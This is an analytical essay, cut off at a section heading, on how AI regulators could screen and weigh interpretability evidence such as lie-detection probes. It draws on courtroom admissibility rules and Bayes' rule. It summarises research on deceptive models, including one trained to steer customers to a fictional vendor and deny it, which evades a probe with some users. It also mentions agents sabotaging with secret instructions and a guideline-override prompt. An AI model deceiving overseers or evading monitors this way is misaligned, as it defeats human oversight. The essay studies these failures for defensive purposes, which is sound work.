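The largest effects come from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated the system's competence and reliability 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 232 people, the label raised these ratings by 2.06 points, and a version that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised them by 2.63. The list showed what the certifier cared about but included no test results. In a third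 experiment, with 846 people from a sample designed to represent the UK population, the increase was smaller, at about 0.8 points, and was similar for job applications and music recommendations. The researchers told the comparison group in that experiment that the system had not received a label, so some of the gap may come from suspicion of the unlabelled system.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no sign that a certificate or proof made people trust an automated financial adviser more. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Some had a human adviser, and the others had a system called FinBot, which came with no assurance, a certificate from a well-known inspection agency, or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Average trust in FinBot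 was 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. People handed over slightly more money with each step up in assurance, from an average of €51,673 to €56,020, but chance could easily explain the difference.

People did think they understood FinBot better with the proof (3.30) than with no assurance (2.95), though they had learned only that such a proof existed, not how FinBot chose investments. This is worrying for interpretability evidence, whose main appeal is the promise of understanding.

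The wording may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. In their third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told people that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. Who issues the certificate also seems to matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, but that people trusted a system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal.

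In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) complain that research on explainable AI often measures people's overall trust without comparing it to how well the system performs, so it can't show whether anyone trusted the system too much. One experiment that did vary performance had 644 people use an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of that research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, certification raised initial trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance. Certification also helped people follow an unreliable system's advice when the advice was correct.

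Warnings may change what people say about a system more than how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people, who saw either no label or one of three labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A label that said only that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. The two that disclosed the flattery lowered trust in the system's moral judgement by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Both effects are small, and the labels had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. A regulator could likewise write a paragraph about a probe's limitations and then rely on the probe about as much as before.

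### From mock jurors to regulators

None of these experiments tested AI regulators, and I would not assume the effects are the same size for them. Unlike a student reading a trial summary, a regulator's technical staff can take weeks over a result, ask for the underlying data and rerun the analysis. If they screened the probe themselves, they also know what their approval meant and have little reason to mistake it for somebody else's endorsement. The gatekeeper effect seems more likely when one body validates a method and another relies on it, or when a minister or a member of the public hears only that a model "passed".

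Expertise protects less well against missing flaws. Hans and Saks (2018) warn in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that judges may have trouble separating sound expert testimony from unsound, both as gatekeepers and factfinders. When researchers in 2000 asked judges to assess an expert's study, 17% said they would admit it, whether or not its design was sound. Judges with scientific training were better at spotting a confound, meaning another difference between the groups that could explain the result, but no better at spotting a missing control group or the risk that the experimenter had biased the outcome. Similarly, a regulator's machine learning specialist might find an error in a probe's code and still overlook that the developer chose the test transcripts.

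Regulators also lack the feedback on performance that led the people identifying bacteria to stop relying on the certificate. If a probe misses a lie, the regulator sees the same clean result it would see if the model were honest, and may not learn of the mistake until the lie causes harm.

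## What would a reliability screen ask of an interpretability method?

A regulator may never find out that a probe missed a lie, so it has to look for the probe's faults before relying on it. That is the job of a reliability screen, a pass-or-fail check that a method must clear before anyone considers its results. Rule 702 and several recent papers on AI evidence suggest four questions for such a screen:

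1. What exact claim is the developer using the result to support?
2. Can this type of output support that claim at all?
3. Has anyone tested the method on cases with known answers, and how often was it wrong?
4. Does the developer's use of the method match those tests?

The remaining *Daubert* factors (peer review, general acceptance and operating standards) can help a regulator decide how far to trust the answers, but a method could do well on all three and still miss most lies.

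### The claim

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a method that is scientifically valid for one purpose is not necessarily valid for another. In the Court's example, a jury can use astronomy to decide whether a particular night was dark, but not whether a full moon made somebody behave irrationally, unless a link between the moon and such behavior has been proven. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* explains that courts call this requirement "fit" and that evidence without it is inadmissible.

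"The model is honest" is far too vague a claim to test a probe against, and even "the model did not lie" needs more detail. Suppose a user asks a model to play a conspiracy theorist, and in that role it says that the government faked the Moon landing. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count this as a lie, because the model's ordinary assistant persona says the opposite and the user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. A probe that doesn't flag the conspiracy theorist has failed on the first view but may be right on the second, so a regulator can't score it until the developer says what the probe is supposed to detect. The evaluation protocol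 that Barez and colleagues recommend starts by specifying the model, the layers, the behaviour and what would count as success.

### The type of output

In *EcoFactor*, licences for lump sums could not support an expert's claim about a rate per unit, however carefully he read them. Interpretability methods can likewise produce the wrong kind of evidence for a claim. The most detailed attempt to check for this problem comes from research on self-driving cars. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) compares what safety standards demand with what explanation methods produce. It derives 19 criteria from a University of York guide to assuring machine-learning systems and three international standards on vehicle safety. The criteria cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents.

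They then scored six explanation methods on every criterion. A method *satisfies* a criterion if its type of output inherently contains what the criterion requires. It gets a *partial* score if the output implies this without guaranteeing it, and it *fails* if the output could never contain it, however well the method is implemented. The quality of any particular result doesn't affect the score.

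Hazard identification has four criteria. The output must contain a directed path from some condition on the road to the dangerous behaviour, give the size of the effect, control for other factors that could explain the association, and list the conditions that trigger the danger. A method earns two points for satisfying a criterion, one for a partial score and none for failing, so the maximum is 8. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with equations attached, satisfies all four and scores 8. The best non-causal method is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. It scores 3, partly because each explanation shows only one path at a time. The gap, as a share of the maximum, is:

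(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues treat causal methods as necessary at any stage where the gap between causal and non-causal scores is at least 30%. Three stages qualify, including data management and incident investigation, which each have a gap of 50%. At the other four stages, non-causal methods did at least as well as causal ones. All three would still qualify if any single score dropped by one step.

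SHAP, the most popular method in the field, does badly on hazard identification. It divides the credit for a prediction among the input features and ranks them. Suppose glare ranks first and traffic density second. The ranking could be the same whether glare made the car misread a signal or merely tended to occur in the evening, when the roads were busier. The ranking doesn't show causal relationships, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

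The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation makes the difference precise. SHAP uses associations such as E(Y | X = x), the average outcome among cases where X happened to equal x. A hazard analysis needs E(Y | do(X = x)), the average outcome if somebody set X to x. More data makes an estimate of the first quantity more precise but doesn't make it an estimate of the second.

The percentages depend on how one reads the standards. An engineer might read the clauses about "cause" as requiring a well-reasoned account, but Priyadershi and colleagues take the word in Pearl's strict sense. They acknowledge that other readings would separate the methods less sharply, and they did all the scoring themselves. But the objection to ranked lists doesn't depend on the exact scores.

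*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) applies a similar approach to European law. It matches properties of explanation methods, such as robustness and faithfulness, to the Act's requirements and ranks the methods by their potential to comply. A ranking helps a developer choose a method, but a regulator also has to know whether the highest-ranked method is good enough.

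### The right type with the wrong content

A causal model with its arrows in the wrong places would still satisfy the first hazard criterion, so Priyadershi and colleagues call admissibility "necessary but not sufficient". Their own pilot is an example. They used 1,996 real driving clips and seven kinds of degraded input (brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor), measured how far each kind pushed an NVIDIA driving model off its path, and fitted a causal model to the results.

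The causal model found a path to the driving error for only three of the seven degradations: brightness, darkness and noise. A looser statistical threshold added fog, but the other three never appeared. A much simpler comparison of clean and degraded clips found effects for all seven, so the causal model had missed real causes. Diagnoses of an error's cause from its downstream signs were right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time.

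SHAP was somewhat useful. In 52.9% of silent failures, where the car's path changed but its written reasoning did not, SHAP ranked the actual problem among its top five features. But in one clip, extra brightness sent the car's path more than 32 metres off as it approached a stop signal, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The researchers conclude that engineers can use such rankings to decide what to investigate, provided nobody presents them as the causal evidence that the standards require.

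All four researchers work for NVIDIA, and they tested a single driving model. They describe the match between the rubric and the pilot as a sanity check, since they knew in advance what type of output each method would produce. The missed causes are more informative because the rubric did not predict them.

A reliability screen would ask whether a probe for lying in a language model detects lying or something that merely accompanies it. Barez and colleagues list causal claims among the inappropriate uses of probing. To test a causal claim, researchers can use amnesic probing, which erases from the model's activations the direction that the probe reads and checks whether the model behaves differently. If it does, and the erasure removed nothing else, the model was using that information. The model may still have been using it even if its behavior doesn't change, because it could have a second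 copy elsewhere.

### Known answers

To measure how often a probe misses lies, a developer needs examples that are definitely lies. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have these for strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create false beliefs in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make her believe anything false. Another model may be role-playing because its instructions describe a fictional scenario. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

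One workaround is to test for knowing falsehoods without testing for intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement is false: the conversation contains the truth, for example in a software tool's output; the model reliably states the truth once researchers remove the pressure to lie; or its training required it to learn the truth. Their training examples rely mainly on the first kind. They estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they checked them against another AI model's judgement.

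Smith and colleagues think this workaround helps but is not enough, because it is still hard to establish what a model believes. *Did you lie?* raises a similar doubt about models trained to keep secrets, which may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. When a probe doesn't flag such a model, either the probe or the label could be wrong.

Even correct labels can mislead if something other than lying separates the two groups. In many training sets, the true statements are also the ones that follow instructions, or that the model was more likely to make anyway. Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to separate these properties. In one, they ask the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, then compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that detects falsehood will flag the wrong answer, while one that detects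 disobedience will flag the correct one.

All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three, which suggests that the earlier probes' training data was at fault rather than linear probes in general. The new probe's training data included correct answers that broke instructions, so passing the bracket test is less impressive than passing the other two.

A regulator also needs error rates at the threshold the developer will use. Papers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, but it missed most deceptive runs when its threshold allowed only 1% false alarms.

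### Why adding up points can fail

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) found a problem with scoring a method on each question and adding up the points. They studied three watermarks, which subtly change a language model's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise its text. Using the *Daubert* factors and US government guidance on digital forensics, they scored each watermark out of 60 on 12 criteria. Each also had to pass three gates: documented error rates, repeatable results, and a limit on how often tampering could raise the detection score.

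A watermark called Unigram passed every gate and scored exactly 40 points, the minimum to pass, but its detector missed 25 of 30 unaltered watermarked texts. Paraphrasing removed the watermark in every case where the detector had found it. The gate for error rates required documentation but set no maximum rate, and points for criteria such as peer review offset the poor detection. None of the three watermarks fully met more than two of the five *Daubert* factors.

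Whether Unigram is "forensically useless", as Tamim and Khan call it, depends on the claim it is used to support. Its detector flagged none of 237 unwatermarked control texts, so a positive result would be fairly good evidence that a text carries the watermark, at least for short texts like those in the experiment and if nobody has forged it. A negative result would be almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. The detector might therefore pass a reliability screen for the first claim but should fail one for the second.

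### Claims without known answers

Nobody knows whether any language model is conscious, so researchers can't check a method for detecting consciousness against known cases. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) proposes an admissibility test for language models' reports about their own inner states that doesn't require known cases. The model must give the same answer however the question is framed, and the "I" in the answer must refer to the model itself. If developers trained the model to give that kind of answer, researchers must also show that the answer depends on an internal state. They must identify that state without relying on the model's reports, change it while keeping the prompt fixed, and check whether the answer changes.

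The models in Šekrst's study did not pass the reliability screen. When asked whether it was conscious, a small model, OLMo 2, said no in 23 of 25 attempts, but it said yes in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The phrase "as an AI language model" was very rare in general training text but appeared about 2,664 times per billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the example dialogues that taught the model to act as an assistant. Šekrst concludes that the trained denials are no more admissible than the affirmations. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that regulators deal with.

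Šekrst would exclude these answers rather than give them little weight, because they read like testimony and so mislead people. A regulator could apply the same test when a model denies having a hidden goal. The requirement to intervene on an internal state is difficult but possible to meet. Šekrst cites a 2025 experiment in which a researcher inserted known concepts into the activations of Anthropic models. Under favourable conditions, the models' reports matched the inserted concept about 20% of the time.

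### Tests that match the use

A probe can do very well in tests that don't cover the case in front of the regulator. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on one model and 0.98 on a larger one. Both figures combined lies the researchers had instructed the model to tell with lies it told spontaneously. When the researchers separated them, the detector was almost perfect on the instructed lies but could barely distinguish the spontaneous ones from the truth, and a regulator is probably more worried about spontaneous lies.

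Smaller differences matter too. Hollinsworth and colleagues run their probes on a follow-up question, such as whether the model did anything the user hadn't asked for. In one set of long tasks, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because vaguer questions caused false alarms. They also set the threshold for 1% false alarms on the same data they used for their reported results, so the rate could differ on new data.

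No test will match a new case perfectly, so a regulator that required a perfect match would exclude every method from every new model. A reasonable minimum is to retest the probe on the new model. This need not take much work, because in most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' transcripts the facts in the conversation determine whether a statement is false, so a developer can reuse the transcripts with a different model.

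### One probe, two claims

Suppose a developer fits one of these probes to a new model, retests it on that model and runs it on thousands of conversations. The developer wants to claim both that the flagged conversations deserve investigation and that the model deceived nobody in the rest.

The first claim should pass. The probe only has to pick out suspicious conversations well enough to be worth the staff's time, and a score is the right output for that. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on simulated tasks in which an agent had secret instructions, and the best ones caught more of the sabotage than a monitor that read the agent's actions. If the threshold is slightly wrong for the new model, staff may waste time on false alarms or miss some cases, but nobody is treating the unflagged conversations as safe. Barez and colleagues accept using probes for this kind of triage but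 reject using probe results to evaluate a model's safety.

The second claim fails on several of the questions. The probe tests only for knowing falsehoods, but the claim covers every kind of deception. There are also no agreed examples of strategic deception from which to calculate a miss rate.

The developer may not have tested the model in the right circumstances either. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal. It behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%, when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, but it caught only 2% of them when the prompt identified a free user.

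The probe may have worked correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users might, in a sense, not believe it has the goal. But a regulator who tested the model only as a free user would have gotten a clean result even though the model was misleading its paying customers.

The developer could still offer the clean result as evidence for the narrower claim that, in these conversations with these users, the probe found no knowing falsehoods of the kinds it can detect, at stated miss and false alarm rates. The result might well pass the screen for that purpose, and the safety case could then use it for that claim only.

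## How can a reliable method be weak evidence that a model is safe?

A regulator who admits a probe's clean result still has to decide how far it lowers the chance that the model has a hidden problem. The regulator can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, using the chance of a problem before the test, the method's miss rate and its false alarm rate. If all three are favourable, a clean result can be strong evidence. It becomes much weaker once the regulator accounts for the chance that the method fails on this model without any sign of failure.

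### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that 10% of new models have a hidden problem. A method for detecting it misses the problem in 5% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 1% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, 1,000 have the problem, and the method reports 50 of them clean. It also reports 8,910 of the 9,000 sound models clean. The chance that a model with a clean result has the problem is therefore:

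50 / (50 + 8,910) = 0.56%

The clean result cuts the chance that the model is flawed from 10% to about 0.6%. Sound models get a clean result 99% of the time and flawed ones 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 20 to 1 in favour of a sound model.

This assumes that error rates measured on other models hold for the new one, which they may not. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. In the worst case for a clean result, the method reports every model clean. A probe would do this if its threshold were far too high, or if it relied on a pattern that the new model doesn't use when it lies.

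Suppose there is a 20% chance that the method has failed silently on the new model. Of the 1,000 flawed models, 200 now get a clean result because the method has failed, and another 40 (5% of the other 800) because of ordinary misses. So do 8,928 of the sound models. The chance of a problem after a clean result becomes:

240 / (240 + 8,928) = 2.6%

Most of the remaining risk comes from silent failure. Eliminating ordinary misses would lower the figure only to 2.2%, while reducing the chance of silent failure from 20% to 5% would lower it to 1.1%. Checking that the method works on the new model is therefore more useful here than improving its miss rate.

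A method can pass a "more likely than not" screen when the regulator is only 51% confident that it works on this model. If the method fails silently when it doesn't work, a clean result lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 5.4%. The result is admissible, but its likelihood ratio is less than 2 to 1.

| Confidence that the method works on this model | Chance of a problem after a clean result | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
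|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 91% |
| 51% | 5.4% | 91% |

The same reasoning applies to any reassuring calculation that might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability that matters is:

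P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

In the example with a 20% chance of silent failure, a clean result raises that chance slightly, to about 22%, because a working method would have flagged some of the models. If the method has failed, its result is worthless and the chance of a problem is still 10%. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same answer as before:

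(0.56% × 78%) + (10% × 22%) = 2.6%

A 20% chance of failure may sound high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a finding that roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes that would not have made the results worthless.

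The 20% is invented, and there is no measured figure for strategic deception to replace it. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simpler lies might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can yet test whether it does. A developer can show that a probe catches ordinary lies told by the new model. That rules out a probe that never flags anything, but the probe could still miss strategic lies, which matter most.

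### Repeating the test

More tests reduce the risk from ordinary misses but not the risk from silent failure. With a 20% chance of silent failure, three clean results bring the chance of a problem down to about 2.2%, and further clean results don't lower it.

The chance of a problem can even go back up as clean results accumulate. Suppose each test of a sound model has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a problem is then about 4.3% after 100 clean results and about 8.5% after 300. A working method would very probably have raised at least one false alarm by then, so the unbroken run suggests that the method is broken. In the long run the regulator is back at 10% and has learned only that the method doesn't work.

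Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in police line-ups. They use error rates from experiments in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time and, by their estimate, picked an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They assume that a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses at these line-ups choose the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, the probability that he is guilty never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick him. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, that probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three.

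Gunn and colleagues think this supports a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to condemn him. An ordinary capital case had 23 judges, and in the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the chance of guilt barely above 50%.

### Why an alarm is stronger

Silent failure does nothing to weaken an alarm, because a method that always reports clean can't raise one. With a 20% chance of silent failure, the method flags 760 of the 1,000 flawed models and 72 of the 9,000 sound ones. The chance that a flagged model has a problem is:

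760 / (760 + 72) = 91%

If the method were certain to work, the figures would be 950 and 90, which give the same answer. Silent failure removes the same share of true and false alarms, so their ratio doesn't change. A regulator who is only 51% sure that a method works should therefore take its alarms as seriously as those of a method certain to work, even though its clean results are very weak evidence that a model is safe.

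This holds only if the method fails by not raising an alarm. A biased line-up fails in the opposite way, by producing identifications regardless of who is guilty. A probe with its threshold set too low would likewise raise false alarms. People would soon suspect a probe that flagged everything, but they might not notice a smaller error. If the false alarm rate on the new model were 10% instead of 1%, an alarm from an otherwise working method would raise the chance of a problem to only 51%. Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take expensive steps in response to it, such as pausing a deployment.

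Alarms are also much weaker when problems are rare. A 10% chance might be reasonable for a whole model, but most individual conversations with it will be innocent. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a lie and that the error rates are as before. Out of a million conversations, 100 contain a lie, and the method flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones:

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

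An alarm makes a lie nearly a hundred times as likely, but the chance of a lie is still only about 1%. That is enough to justify reading the conversation, but not accusing the model of lying in it. If a second method with the same error rates and independent mistakes also flagged the conversation, the chance of a lie would rise to about 47%.

### Blind spots and shared weaknesses

So far the example has assumed that the method looks for every hidden problem. Suppose instead that 6% of models lie and 4% have some other problem, such as a tendency to delete files without permission, which a probe for lying would not detect. The probe works perfectly well and has the same error rates. Of 10,000 models, it gives a clean result to 30 of the 600 that lie, 396 of the 400 with the other problem and 8,910 of the 9,000 sound ones. The chance of some hidden problem after a clean result is:

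(30 + 396) / (30 + 396 + 8,910) = 4.6%

The probe has almost eliminated the risk of lying but left the other risk unchanged, and the total risk is now higher than it was with a 20% chance of silent failure. Making the probe more accurate at detecting lies would barely lower that total.

Adding another kind of evidence helps more if it can't fail for the same reason as the existing evidence. Suppose two methods each have the original error rates and a 20% chance of failing silently. If they fail independently, two clean results lower the chance of a problem to about 0.6%. If whatever disables one also disables the other, the chance falls only to 2.2%, which is no better than running the first method twice. Ord and colleagues likewise note that a second argument reduces the risk left by a flaw in the first, provided the two are independent.

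Two probes that developers trained on the same transcripts probably aren't independent, since a mistake in the labels would affect both. The model that secretly promoted Bird Labs is a less obvious case of dependent evidence. With free users, it behaved normally and the probe missed nearly all of its false denials, so a behavioural test and a probe would both have found nothing wrong, for the same reason. Someone who counted the two results as independent evidence would have been overconfident, even though the behavioural test examined the model's outputs and the probe examined its activations.

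Small doubts about the parts of an argument can also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The conclusion depended on seven components all holding. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each one. Confidence of 95% in each would give only about 70% overall.

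They suggest that a safety case might be stronger if several different arguments supported the same claim. A developer can also make a more modest claim. Barrett and colleagues explain that it is hard to show with much confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, but it may be easier to defend a claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is no higher than a given limit. The regulator would then have to decide whether the more modest claim is good enough.

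### Small samples

A developer has to estimate the 5% miss rate in the example by testing the method on known problems. If the method catches all 20 problems in a test, the observed miss rate is zero, but a method with a true miss rate of nearly 14% would also catch all 20 about one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test the method on 59 known problems and get no misses.

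The same arithmetic applies to testing the model itself. Suppose a regulator runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the model failed 1% of the time, the chance of that would be:

0.99^300 = 4.9%

The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a model that handles a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a single trial failed, the regulator would need about 470 trials in total, rather than 300, to support the 1% limit. And if an interpretability method decides whether each trial was a failure, 300 clean trials provide no evidence of safety when that method has failed silently.

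These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and words each one in ten ways, for a total of 300 trials. If the wording doesn't affect the model's behavior, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the limit is nearly 10% instead of 1%.

Engineers who assess other safety-critical software have the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that failures often cluster, as when a sudden change in driving conditions causes a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. They worked out the least confidence an assessor could justifiably have in a system after testing, given doubts about whether the test results are independent. They found, much as in the line-up result, that unless assessors start with enough confidence in the system, successful tests will eventually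 make them *less* confident that it is reliable enough. They call testing futile in that situation. They also found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, so a regulator needn't dismiss every result that relies on it.

### How much evidence there is

The word "weight" has another meaning in probability theory. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes used it for the amount of relevant evidence behind a judgement. In this sense, new relevant evidence always adds weight, even if it makes the conclusion less probable. "Completeness" is a less confusing name for this.

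The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known puzzle that shows why completeness matters. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but the organiser issued only 499 tickets. The organiser sues one spectator for getting in without paying and offers no other evidence. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet it would seem unjust to find him liable, and one explanation is that the evidence is too thin. Conversely, a prosecutor may have a great deal of evidence against someone whose unshakeable alibi makes the probability of guilt low.

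Two regulators could both use Bayes' rule to put the chance of a hidden problem at 2.6%, one from a single clean probe result and the other from months of behavioural tests, audits and monitoring data, some of it worrying and most of it reassuring. The first regulator still has many obvious questions to ask, and would gain much more than the second by delaying the decision until someone has answered them.

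Missing evidence is more troubling when the developer has it and leaves it out. Suppose a developer runs three independent methods, each with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and reports only one clean result. A flawed model has a 14% chance of producing at least one clean result, and the chance that the model is flawed after such a report is about 1.6% instead of 0.6%.

According to the encyclopedia, if a party fails to produce relevant evidence in its possession, a court may hold that against it. Critics reply that nobody can say how much to hold against the party without knowing what the missing evidence contains, and that it would be better for the judge to make the party produce it. The critics' approach suits a regulator well, because asking for all the results is easier than guessing how the missing ones would change the calculation.

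### Is screening only a rough kind of weighing?

The table partly supports a serious objection to screening. Reliability is a matter of degree, and the weight of a clean result rises smoothly with it, so a screen seems only to round the lower weights down to zero. Nance (2003), in *Reliability and the Admissibility of Experts*, argues that courts should stop treating expertise as either reliable or unreliable. Haack (2016), in *Mind the Analytical Gap!*, agrees that reliability comes in degrees and finds that this doesn't match admissibility, which is all or nothing.

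The objection is strongest near the screen's threshold. A clean result leaves a 5.4% chance of a problem if the method had a 51% chance of working, and a 5.6% chance if it had a 49% chance of working. A "more likely than not" screen admits the first result and excludes the second, so the regulator treats the second model as though its risk were still 10%. Someone who could apply Bayes' rule perfectly, with accurate figures, would not need such a screen, because admitting a useless method, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would not change their estimate.

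In *Expert Evidence in Flatland*, Faigman replies to Nance that continuous scales often have thresholds, such as the freezing point of water. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because passing a 50% chance of working doesn't change a probe in the way that freezing changes water.

Faigman's better argument is that a screen affects what evidence people produce. He writes that when courts demand more testing than a field has done, the testing gets done, and often only then. Without a screen, a developer could use an untested probe that might well work to lower the estimated risk from 10% to 5.4%. The developer would get no credit under a screen until somebody had tested the probe.

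The regulator also needs figures to put into Bayes' rule. If nobody has tested a probe on anything like the new model, the chance that it works could be almost any number, and the risk after a clean result could be anywhere between 0.6% and 10%. A regulator who picked a figure in that range would be relying on their own guess. The screen's main purpose is to establish whether there is enough information about the method to weigh its results at all, not to weigh them roughly.

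The example also shows that a method's reliability doesn't by itself determine how much weight a result has. The method has a 51% chance of working whether it raises an alarm or reports a clean result, but the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 1 and the clean result less than 2 to 1. A screen that rejected every method with less than a 50% chance of working would therefore throw out alarms that should be taken seriously. It makes more sense to screen a method separately for each claim. The probe, for example, could flag conversations for review but could not show that the rest were honest.

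Where to set the threshold is partly a policy decision. According to Faigman, a judge screening expert evidence can admit an invalid claim or exclude a valid one, and for a given amount of research, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. An AI regulator might reasonably set a higher threshold for a clean result offered as a reason to release a model than for an alarm offered as a reason to investigate it.

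Nance proposes a different test: whether the party offering the evidence could reasonably have obtained something more reliable. This would work well against a developer who could easily have retested a probe on the new model but didn't. It would work badly for strategic deception because nobody has a properly tested detector, so even a very poor one might pass as the best available. Faigman makes the same criticism of Nance's proposal more generally, arguing that judges should ask whether better evidence ought to exist as well as whether it does.

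A screen can also be too strict, which worries Haack more. Her example is *Glastetter v. Novartis* (2000), in which a woman had a brain haemorrhage after taking Parlodel, a drug that stops lactation. The judge excluded her experts' testimony that the drug caused it. On Haack's reading, he alternated between saying that the experts had not shown their opinion to be reliable and saying that they had not proved it. He seemed to assume that testimony is inadmissible unless it can establish a disputed fact on its own, which confuses admissibility with sufficiency.

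*Kuhn v. Wyeth* (2012) is Haack's example of a court that kept them separate. The plaintiffs' expert believed that short-term use of a hormone drug could cause breast cancer, although a major study had found no increase in risk. The appeals court held that the plaintiffs had to show that their expert had reached his view by sound scientific methods, but didn't have to disprove the study.

A regulator could easily repeat the *Glastetter* mistake with interpretability evidence. Suppose the regulator will approve a model only if the chance of a hidden problem is below 1%. If a method has a 20% chance of silent failure, one clean result leaves the chance of a hidden problem at 2.6%, which is too high. Two clean results from methods that fail independently lower it to about 0.6%, which meets the standard. If the regulator required each result to meet the 1% standard by itself, it would exclude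 both and reject a model that the evidence as a whole supports.

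## How well do interpretability methods find problems planted on purpose?

To decide how much weight to give a clean result, a regulator needs to know how often the method misses real problems and how often it flags sound models. Hardly anyone has models with confirmed hidden goals to measure this on, so researchers train a flaw, called a planted problem, into a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

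Auditors usually have several kinds of tools, and nearly all auditors can at least talk to the model. An audit may therefore succeed because of those conversations, a search of the training data, or interpretability. Some of the best-known audits used no interpretability tools, so their success is not evidence for interpretability.

### The hidden-objective audit

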